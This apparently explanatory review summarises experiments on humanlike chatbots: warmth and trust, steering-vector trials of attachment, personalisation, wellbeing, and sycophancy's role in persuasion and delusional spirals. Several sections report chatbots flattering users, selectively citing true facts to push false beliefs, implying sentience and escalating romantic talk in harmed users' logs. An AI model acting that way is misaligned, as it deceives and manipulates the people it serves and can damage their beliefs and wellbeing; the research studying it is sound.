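In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's beliefs about the models directly. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 people to watch no video or one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The participants then rated how far such models had 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 among everyone else. The video increased ratings for thinking and emotion by about half a point each but did not change ratings for bodily capacities, such as tiredness.

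Crediting the models with more of a mind did not make people trust them more. Those who watched the companion video rated their trust in the models' outputs at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video. Ratings from people who watched the machine video or no video fell in between. If anything, a company that wants users to trust its chatbot's answers might do better to call it a tool.

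### Following a chatbot's advice

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically. Each participant received three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random.

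Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (estimated coefficient 0.72, p = .030). Someone with an even chance of accepting a neutral chatbot's mistake would have about a two-in-three chance of accepting a warm chatbot's mistake.

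Warmth did not detectably change whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed mostly habitual, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. The researchers think warmth influenced people without their noticing, because it affected which source they believed when sources disagreed. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining why they did or didn't trust the chatbot. That fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't confirm it, since people often leave out things that influenced them.

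This result should be treated cautiously because Yazan and colleagues included warmth in at least eight statistical models, and it was significant in only one. Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers, even when the chatbot was wrong. This can be consistent with the result because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's mistake could still choose another wrong answer. Many people also left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

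In *Personalized to Persuade*, the same three researchers (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested warmth again with an AI that contradicted experts. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. After talking to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, they made both judgments again.

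All the assistants used the same counterarguments, but some were warm and some were neutral. Some also tailored their explanations with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualisation. The neutral assistant without tailoring was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced the drop in confidence in the experts by about seven points on a 100-point scale, and tailoring alone had much the same effect. The assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade. But the warm and tailored answers were also easier to read, and the tailored ones were longer, so the reason is hard to identify.

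People's decisions hardly varied with the assistant's manner. With every version, including the neutral one, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the assistant argued against it. Neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed trust. But nobody read the counterarguments without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their minds after reading them in a plain memo.

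Chen and colleagues also measured reliance, in a second study with 604 people in August 2025. Participants watched either a video or nothing, then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people could dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

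The companion video again led people to credit language models with more mental capacities, but it did not make them rely on Theta more. Participants agreed with Theta's answers 77% of the time after the companion video, 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video and 76% after no video. The machine video seemed to make people more alert to contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all participants.

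Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. But when Chen and colleagues used videos to strengthen such beliefs in an experiment, reliance did not increase. The correlation may therefore arise because people who find ChatGPT useful both think highly of it and follow its advice. However, the videos changed beliefs only modestly, and a larger change might have affected reliance.

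### Which designs could detect overreliance

An experiment can detect overreliance only if some of the AI's advice is wrong, or if people clearly should have checked it. Most of these experiments met neither condition.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Rated trust | Behaviour | Was some advice wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* | Appearance and delivery; sociability | No significant overall change | Same points sent, more messages | Not tested |
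| Reani and colleagues | Photograph, name, style | No significant change | Not measured | Not tested |
| Yazan and colleagues on checking answers | Warmth | Not tested as an outcome | More agreement with wrong answers | Yes, half |
| Yazan and colleagues on expert advice | Warmth, tailoring | No significant change | No detectable change in decisions | No correct answer existed |
| Chen and colleagues | Videos about language models | Lower after companion video than tool video | No overall change in agreement | Yes, half |

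The three experiments that varied the chatbot's own cues and measured trust found no overall increase, although only the trust game ruled out more than a small effect. The results on influence are mixed. Warmth made people more likely to agree with wrong answers about facts, but it made an assistant less persuasive when it argued against experts. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain, and that participants had little reason to worry about being wrong about an imaginary city. Both effects of warmth were only just significant (p = .030 and p = .031), so either could disappear in a larger study.

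Only the experiment on checking answers both changed the chatbot's cues and included deliberate mistakes. Chen and colleagues also planted mistakes, but they changed what people had heard about AI, not how the chatbot behaved. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used a more realistic method. It inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's replies during three kinds of task, gave people a search engine as well, and measured how much of the misinformation reached their finished work. Repeating this study with a humanlike and a plain chatbot would test the critics' claim much more directly than another questionnaire about trust.

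Such an experiment should also record at which step people go wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier studies by whether they measured if people doubted a wrong answer (scepticism), checked it (verification) or acted on it (reliance). If warmth works as Yazan and colleagues think, it affects the final choice and not the decision to check, so a reminder to check answers might not help. Humanlike cues are also only one possible cause of overreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point to model characteristics, system design and users' cognitive biases.

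Tests of warmth need a chatbot that gives both right and wrong answers, because warmth may make people agree with it more in either case. In the experiment on checking answers, the estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right (0.66, p = .057) as when it was wrong (0.72). Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, the benefit and the harm would roughly cancel out, which may be why warmth had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. If a chatbot is nearly always right, the same warmth could make people more accurate on average but less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

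## Does a companionable chatbot create attachment, and does it leave people worse off?

A warm manner makes people somewhat more attached to a chatbot, even when the model and the subject of conversation stay the same. Trials of up to four weeks have not found that a warm manner makes people lonelier or more depressed on average, or that it does them lasting good.

Studying attachment takes longer experiments than studying trust. An early month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, described in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), showed that by deliberately building a relationship with people, a computer character can affect how much they like it, trust it and want to keep using it. Most later evidence came from people who had chosen to use a companion app. They may have been lonelier than other people from the start, so researchers cannot tell how much of their attachment the app's manner caused.

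The best causal evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of one model and followed them for a month.

### Liking and wanting

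Their trial uses a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or prolong that experience. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always, as when a gambler keeps returning to a game that has stopped being fun.

Attachment that deepens as enjoyment fades is not always a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. Emotional dependence on an AI, as used here, means attachment that continues or grows without benefit to the user. A trial therefore has to measure enjoyment, attachment and wellbeing separately, and more than once.

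### One model with five manners

Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's manner with a steering vector. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations, and a trait such as warmth corresponds roughly to a direction in those numbers. Anthropic finds such directions by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait with its activations when it doesn't. It then adds the difference to the model's activations to check that the behaviour changes.

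The Oxford team trained its vector instead. Language models wrote thousands of example conversations, each with one reply written to build a relationship with the user and one written to avoid doing so. The researchers then searched for a vector that made the first kind of reply more likely when added to the model's activations, and the second kind more likely when subtracted. Steering changes the activations at one middle layer from h to h + λv, where v is the vector and λ (lambda) sets the dose. The team used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at +1 it told jokes, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the user. At 0 it behaved as Meta had released it.

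The trial randomly assigned people to five versions of the same model, which avoids the problems of comparing different products. Steering also keeps a model's style more stable than a system prompt does. When simulated users asked a prompted model to change its style midway ("act more like a tool"), its score for relationship-seeking behaviour shifted by about four points out of ten. The scores of models steered harder than those in the trial shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

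Steering can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether the versions differed in quality. In a separate study, 297 people rated the conversations. Their ratings of warmth rose steadily with the dose, while coherence ratings showed no significant trend. On most of twelve standard tests, which covered areas such as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the steered versions stayed within 2–5% of the original. The exception was sycophancy, or how readily the model told users what they wanted to hear, which rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used.

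### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants. Every weekday for four weeks, participants chatted with their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned half to discuss personal topics, such as health and relationships, and half to debate UK policy. Independently of topic, half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started completed the trial.

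Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the studies, so comparisons between one session and a month of use are less reliable than comparisons between the five versions.

Most of the results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones on 0–100 scales. Warmth raised every self-reported measure of attachment. People felt better understood (by 10.34 points), sadder when the week's conversations ended (6.04), more reliant on the AI (2.71) and more comfortable sharing personal thoughts (2.47). They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (5.83). A single session had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

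People did not rate the warm versions as more helpful. The difference was 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29), so any real difference is probably too small to notice. This is encouraging for separability, because the colder versions produced less attachment and seemed just as useful. But these are only ratings, and people can find advice helpful even when it isn't good.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People had tired slightly of the warm chatbots and had come to like the cold ones more. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased in all groups, and a little faster in the warm ones (by 0.61 points a week for each unit of dose, p = .045). People's sense of being understood declined, and it did so faster with warmth. Liking and wanting did diverge,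 but the evidence from sadness is weak, because most of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because the strongest displays of emotion and claims of personal experience put people off. The same researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a dose of 0.28. Relationship-seeking behaviour had been increasing by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. If that trend continued, ordinary assistants would now be close to the dose that produced the most attachment, but nobody has repeated the measurement on the models of late 2026.

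Companies may end up at that dose without intending to create attachment. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between replies in short conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues argue that relying on these preferences overestimates how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

The month also changed what people believed about AI. They still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but warmth moved their ratings 14.48 points towards "friend". Warmth also made AI seem 11.01 points more conscious to them and slightly increased their belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings, by 4.93 points. A single session did not change this last belief. In the much shorter experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, humanlike design had no significant effect on ratings of consciousness, so such beliefs may change only with repeated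 contact.

### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly. Kirk and colleagues therefore calculated two trends for each participant, one for liking (how engaging and likeable they found the AI) and one for wanting (how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended). Both trends rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency.

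Warmth made that last pattern more common. The researchers report a "number needed to harm" of 23. This epidemiological measure is 1 divided by the difference in risk between two groups, so the difference here is about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that about 21% of people with a cold chatbot and 25% of those with a warm one showed the pattern. In a group of 23 people, roughly five would show it with a cold chatbot and six with a warm one.

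The number was 11 when people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics were compared with people who had neither. That implies rates of about 27% and 18%, respectively. This combination of warmth and emotional topics is closer to how people use companion apps.

These figures are less alarming than the word "harm" suggests. The researchers classified people only by the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts as showing a signal of dependency. They did not diagnose anyone or show that anyone's life had suffered. The estimate is also imprecise. Its p-value of .025 comes from a test that looked for a difference in only one direction, and a conventional two-sided test would give about .05. By that two-sided standard, the data are compatible both with one extra person in every 12 and with almost no difference.

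Even so, a small extra risk would matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users if the pattern does lead to harm, though a four-week trial cannot establish whether it does.

### Which part of the manner creates attachment?

The trial shows that relationship-seeking behaviour as a whole causes attachment, but not which part of it is responsible. The vector added humanlike cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. It also added things that friends do to build a bond, such as gradually revealing more about themselves and showing a personal interest. A designer could keep "I" and a light tone but drop the made-up personal disclosures, or do the reverse, and we can't tell from the trial which change would reduce attachment more.

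The cold versions actively avoided a relationship with the user, so they were colder than an ordinary assistant. Making an existing product somewhat plainer would therefore probably make less difference than switching from the warm version to the cold one.

Sycophancy is a more serious problem for interpreting the trial. The warmer versions were probably also more agreeable, so people may have felt understood because the chatbot took their side rather than because it seemed human. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving every chatbot the same instructions about tone and varying only how it treated the user's opinions. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an AI that affirmed, stayed neutral on or challenged their views, or had no AI to talk to.

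Affirmation alone produced much of the effect that warmth had in the British trial. People felt more understood by the affirming AI than by the neutral one, and the difference widened over time, although neither AI remembered earlier conversations. On a seven-point scale, users felt 0.56 points less understood by the neutral AI than by other people, but only 0.13 points less understood by the affirming AI. In a related experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one, mainly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Some of the attachment that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from agreement. Removing the jokes and simulated feelings might not prevent that attachment unless the chatbot also became less agreeable.

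Most of the evidence on attachment comes from people's reports of their own feelings. Kirk and colleagues tried to check these reports against behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so anyone who said goodbye did so on unpaid time. 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that the ratings had some validity.

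But overall, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to the warm versions than to the cold ones. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, and the coldest got more than its manner would suggest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse towards it afterwards, compared with between 2.0% and 3.5% for the other four versions. Perhaps some people had hoped it would soften at the end. This behavioural check therefore supports the claim that people grew attached, but gives only mixed support to the claim that warmth was the reason.

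### The subject of conversation mattered too

Talking about personal matters had effects regardless of the chatbot's manner. The table shows the difference each factor made in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in points out of 100 except in the last row.

| Outcome | Warm manner instead of cold | Personal topics instead of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |
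| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

The AI's manner affected how people saw it more than the topic did, but the topic had more effect on how much they relied on it and confided in it. Some of the topic's effect is unsurprising, because people debating government policy have few problems to bring back the next day. But personal topics also raised the proportion of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, and warmth raised it by almost the same amount.

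Making a chatbot colder would therefore remove only some of the causes of attachment if people still discussed their troubles with it every evening. The other causes would be hard to remove, because people choose what to talk about, and many would find a chatbot less useful if it refused to discuss personal problems.

### Memory and personalisation

The trials so far suggest that a chatbot's memory matters much less to attachment than its manner, even though a chatbot that asks how the interview went resembles a friend. Participants in the British study did notice the memory. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave the versions with memory 83.6 points out of 100 and those without it 33.0. But memory did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful, or affect wellbeing. It did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by 2.98 points) and more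 conscious (by 4.53).

Warmth may create some of the same impression as memory. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm version rated how much it remembered 13.2 points higher than those with a cold version.

A later Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), focused on personalisation. For five days, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's AI received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events, and a third group's AI knew nothing about them. People noticed the personalisation, but did not feel closer to the personalised versions than to the unpersonalised one. Closeness grew by 0.15 points per session in all three groups, with no significant difference in how fast it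 grew.

Personalisation also made no difference to how many of the AI's impossible suggestions people accepted in a test of overreliance. But it may have affected privacy, because people whose AI remembered them revealed more personal facts as the days went by. The number per session grew by about 0.25 a day, compared with 0.16 for people whose AI knew nothing about them. They did not describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed they were revealing more. The researchers had not planned this analysis and did not correct it for multiple comparisons, and the difference in the overall average narrowly missed statistical significance.

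Akbulut and colleagues report that after five days, people whose AI remembered them or knew nothing about them were less comfortable asking other humans for advice, but people whose AI had a questionnaire profile of them were not. The researchers suggest that an AI feels like a machine when it draws on a large file of facts and feels human when it recalls yesterday's conversation. If so, an AI could personalise its help without imitating a friend. But people felt no closer to the AI with memory than to the one with a profile, which counts against that explanation. Memory also can't easily explain the result for the AI that knew nothing about its users.

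The groups' instructions differed in more than the personal information. After the first day, people with either personalised AI were less inclined to take its advice, even though the version with memory had nothing stored yet. Something in the instructions to personalise probably caused this, rather than the memory.

Neither trial tested months of shared history with a character the user had chosen. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, treats shared history as one thing that deepens a bond, and recommends that designers avoid using memory to make a user feel exclusively tied to the AI. Five days or four weeks of summaries may be too little history to deepen a bond. For now, memory looks like a minor cause of attachment in the short term, and its effect over longer periods appears untested.

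### Are people worse off?

In the British trial, four weeks with a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on psychosocial health compared with a cold one. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into two scores. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects, good or bad. Warmth improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.53 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

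People who discussed personal topics finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. But compared with people who had only a single session, those who discussed personal topics were no worse off, while those who debated policy were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people who discussed personal topics missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, though the comparison with single-session users was not randomised.

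*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that also found no average effect from the kind of chatbot people used. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Over four weeks, the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation significantly changed their loneliness, their contact with other people, their emotional dependence on the AI or their problematic use of it. This result comes from the team's October 2025 revision, which supersedes the findings released that March.

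Fang and colleagues' result for emotional dependence does not necessarily conflict with the British trial, because the two studies tested different things. Fang and colleagues compared an engaging voice with a neutral one, while the British trial compared a chatbot that confides in the user with one that keeps its distance. The difference between the voices may be smaller. Fang and colleagues also had only about 330 users in each mode, so they were less likely to detect an effect as small as those in the British trial. Their result still weakens any claim that humanlike cues in general create dependence, since an engaging voice is one of the most humanlike cues a company can add.

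In the same trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, the trial can't establish whether heavy use harmed people or whether people who were already lonely or troubled talked to the chatbot more.

Neither of these trials had a group that spent the month without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games without AI for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships, although a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

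Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more also anthropomorphised the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater impact on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano consider this a possible cause for concern. However, they measured impact as distance from a neutral answer in either direction, so someone who said Replika had greatly helped their friendships scored as high as someone who said it had greatly harmed them. As in the financial-advice experiment by Reani and colleagues, the researchers could not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed to each person.

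The clearest sign of harm in a trial came from the study of affirmation. After three weeks, people with the affirming AI rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI (d = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as before, but seemed to enjoy it less. Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that friends who sometimes disagree or misunderstand seem like harder work when compared with an AI that never does. The effect is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. Both chatbots also had the same instructions on tone, so the result is evidence against constant agreement more than against a humanlike manner.

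Studies of people who already use companion apps report worse outcomes than the trials do. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and concluded that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. Stanford researchers who studied the same app found that it may reinforce loneliness in people with few social ties, as ICT&Health reported in *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). But *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of how chatbots respond to users who are becoming dependent on them, cites two studies that found chatbot use reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

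Following the same people over time shows whether chatbot use or feeling worse came first, but it does not rule out a common cause. A divorce, for example, might lead someone to see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. The observational studies do, however, include people the trials largely missed: those who are isolated and spend hours a day with a companion. A representative sample of British adults contains few such people, and a few hours of paid conversation spread over a month is very different from how they use a chatbot. An average effect of zero in such a sample is compatible with serious harm to a small number of people, and the trials were too short and their samples too general to detect it.

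## Which harms remain when the AI speaks like a machine?

A chatbot that sounded like a machine could still tell users they were right when they were wrong, reinforce a false belief, persuade them with bad evidence, or make mistakes that nobody checked. None of these harms depends on the user seeing a person in the system, so a company could delete every "I" and every expression of sympathy without preventing them. Large experiments support this argument for flattery and persuasion, but the evidence for delusion is a mathematical model and a small number of case reports.

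### Agreeable advice in a neutral tone

An AI can be sycophantic in any tone. "You did the right thing, and I'm proud of you" and "The actions described were reasonable" give the same verdict, though only the first sounds like a friend.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the AI's tone matters. It first measures how often 11 language models take the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

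The researchers then asked 804 people to imagine they had written one of four such posts and to read a single reply. Half the replies agreed with the writer and half disagreed. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the team varied the tone by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the manner of a close friend, keeping the content the same but adding phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you".

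People who read an agreeing reply rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who read a disagreeing one, and were 1.3 points less willing to apologise or make amends. A friendly tone did not significantly affect either rating or change the effect of agreement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "stylistic modifications are unlikely to be effective as interventions".

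In a second experiment, 801 people read the neutral replies, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. The label did not significantly change how much agreement swayed them, although they trusted replies labelled as human more. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Agreement from the chatbot again made them surer that they were right, by one point, and less willing to make amends, by half a point.

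These results are strong evidence that agreement does harm even without a friendly manner, but weaker evidence that the manner adds no harm of its own. Only the experiment with imagined disputes varied the tone, and each participant read one reply. With about 200 people for each combination of tone and verdict, it could have missed a modest effect. The experiment also had no neutral verdict, so part of the two-point gap may come from people who were swayed by being told they were wrong.

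### How a rational user can be led astray

News reports use "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiraling" for cases in which people become dangerously sure of something outlandish after long conversations with a chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a false belief can grow even when the user doesn't mistake the chatbot for a wise friend.

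Their imaginary user reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and she starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two relevant facts, such as two news stories. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger.
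3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever supports the opinion she has just voiced.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence.

A fact that points towards danger would turn up 60% of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe, so each one multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 (60/40). Each fact that points towards safety divides those odds by 1.5.

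| Facts pointing to danger, minus facts pointing to safety | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Her confidence that they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

Only 40% of the facts an impartial chatbot reports suggest that vaccines are dangerous, so over many rounds the user almost always learns the truth. A second chatbot never lies, but it always picks the more agreeable of two facts. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it reports evidence of danger unless both facts point to safety. Both do so 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so she hears evidence of danger the other 64% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, she hears evidence of danger only if both facts point that way, which happens 16% of the time.

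The more she believes in the danger, the more often she says so, and the more often she hears evidence for it. With these numbers, the tipping point comes when she is about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Above that, the average reply pushes her further from the truth. An unlucky run of three facts at the start is enough to take her past it. Every fact she hears is true and she weighs each one correctly, but she doesn't know that the chatbot is selecting them.

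Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Half did when the chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. Restricting it to true facts lowered the rate, but the rate still rose with sycophancy. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also lowered the rate a great deal, because they could notice the pattern and discount the replies. Warned users remained at some risk, however, and a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true facts misled them more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention.

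Nothing in the model is humanlike, so the same arithmetic would apply to a search page that listed agreeable results first. But the model shows only that harm can arise this way. Its simulated user has no doctor, friend or newspaper to consult, and the researchers chose the probabilities for convenience, so the simulated rates are weak evidence of how often real people are misled.

### What the chat logs contain

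In real cases of harm, chatbots seem less impersonal. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 had died by suicide. An AI model sorted the messages into 28 categories, and its labels matched the researchers' on 78% of a sample.

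Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages in the logs. The chatbots implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21% of their messages, and did so in all but one participant's logs. Every participant expressed friendship or romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

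A humanlike manner probably matters more to some of these delusions than to others. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. A machine-like system that kept praising such a theory could still encourage belief in it, as the mathematical model describes. About half involved the belief that the AI was sentient. A chatbot's claims about itself can serve as evidence for that belief, so a system that made no such claims would give the user less evidence for it. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character in the story.

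All of this is based on case reports. The participants volunteered or were found through a support group and journalists, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. There was no comparison group of untroubled users, whose chatbots may have flattered them just as much. Most of the messages came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied some of the logs, has documented almost 300 cases, but it is impossible to tell from reported cases alone how common the problem is or what caused it.

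Two widely reported cases match one prediction of the model. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues note that, in the transcripts, both men came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

For persuasion, researchers can compare content and manner more directly, because they can count the factual claims in a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models set up to change their minds. Each model followed one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Several came from research on how people persuade one another, including storytelling, moral reframing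 (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening without judgment and exchanging personal experiences).

Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing and deep canvassing were less effective than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

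Across all the experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, or 75% among models that AI companies had trained for release. The rest cannot be attributed to the AI's manner alone, since it also includes differences between models and in the quality of their arguments. The experiments did not vary cues such as "I", a name or an apology, but they did show that techniques for building a connection with the listener were less effective than providing information.

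When one version of GPT-4o used a fact-based strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. A plain, impersonal list of claims could contain the same errors.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI became less persuasive when it was made to seem more human. At first, the AI models were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The researchers then made the AI write short messages at human speed, averaging 55 words after a pause of about a minute and a half, instead of 294 words almost instantly. People rated this version 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive, which left it level with debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation,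 down from about 37.

People also felt less understood by the slower AI and enjoyed the conversation less, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of information. It does show that the loss of information outweighed any persuasive benefit of seeming human. Most of the AI's influence was temporary, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

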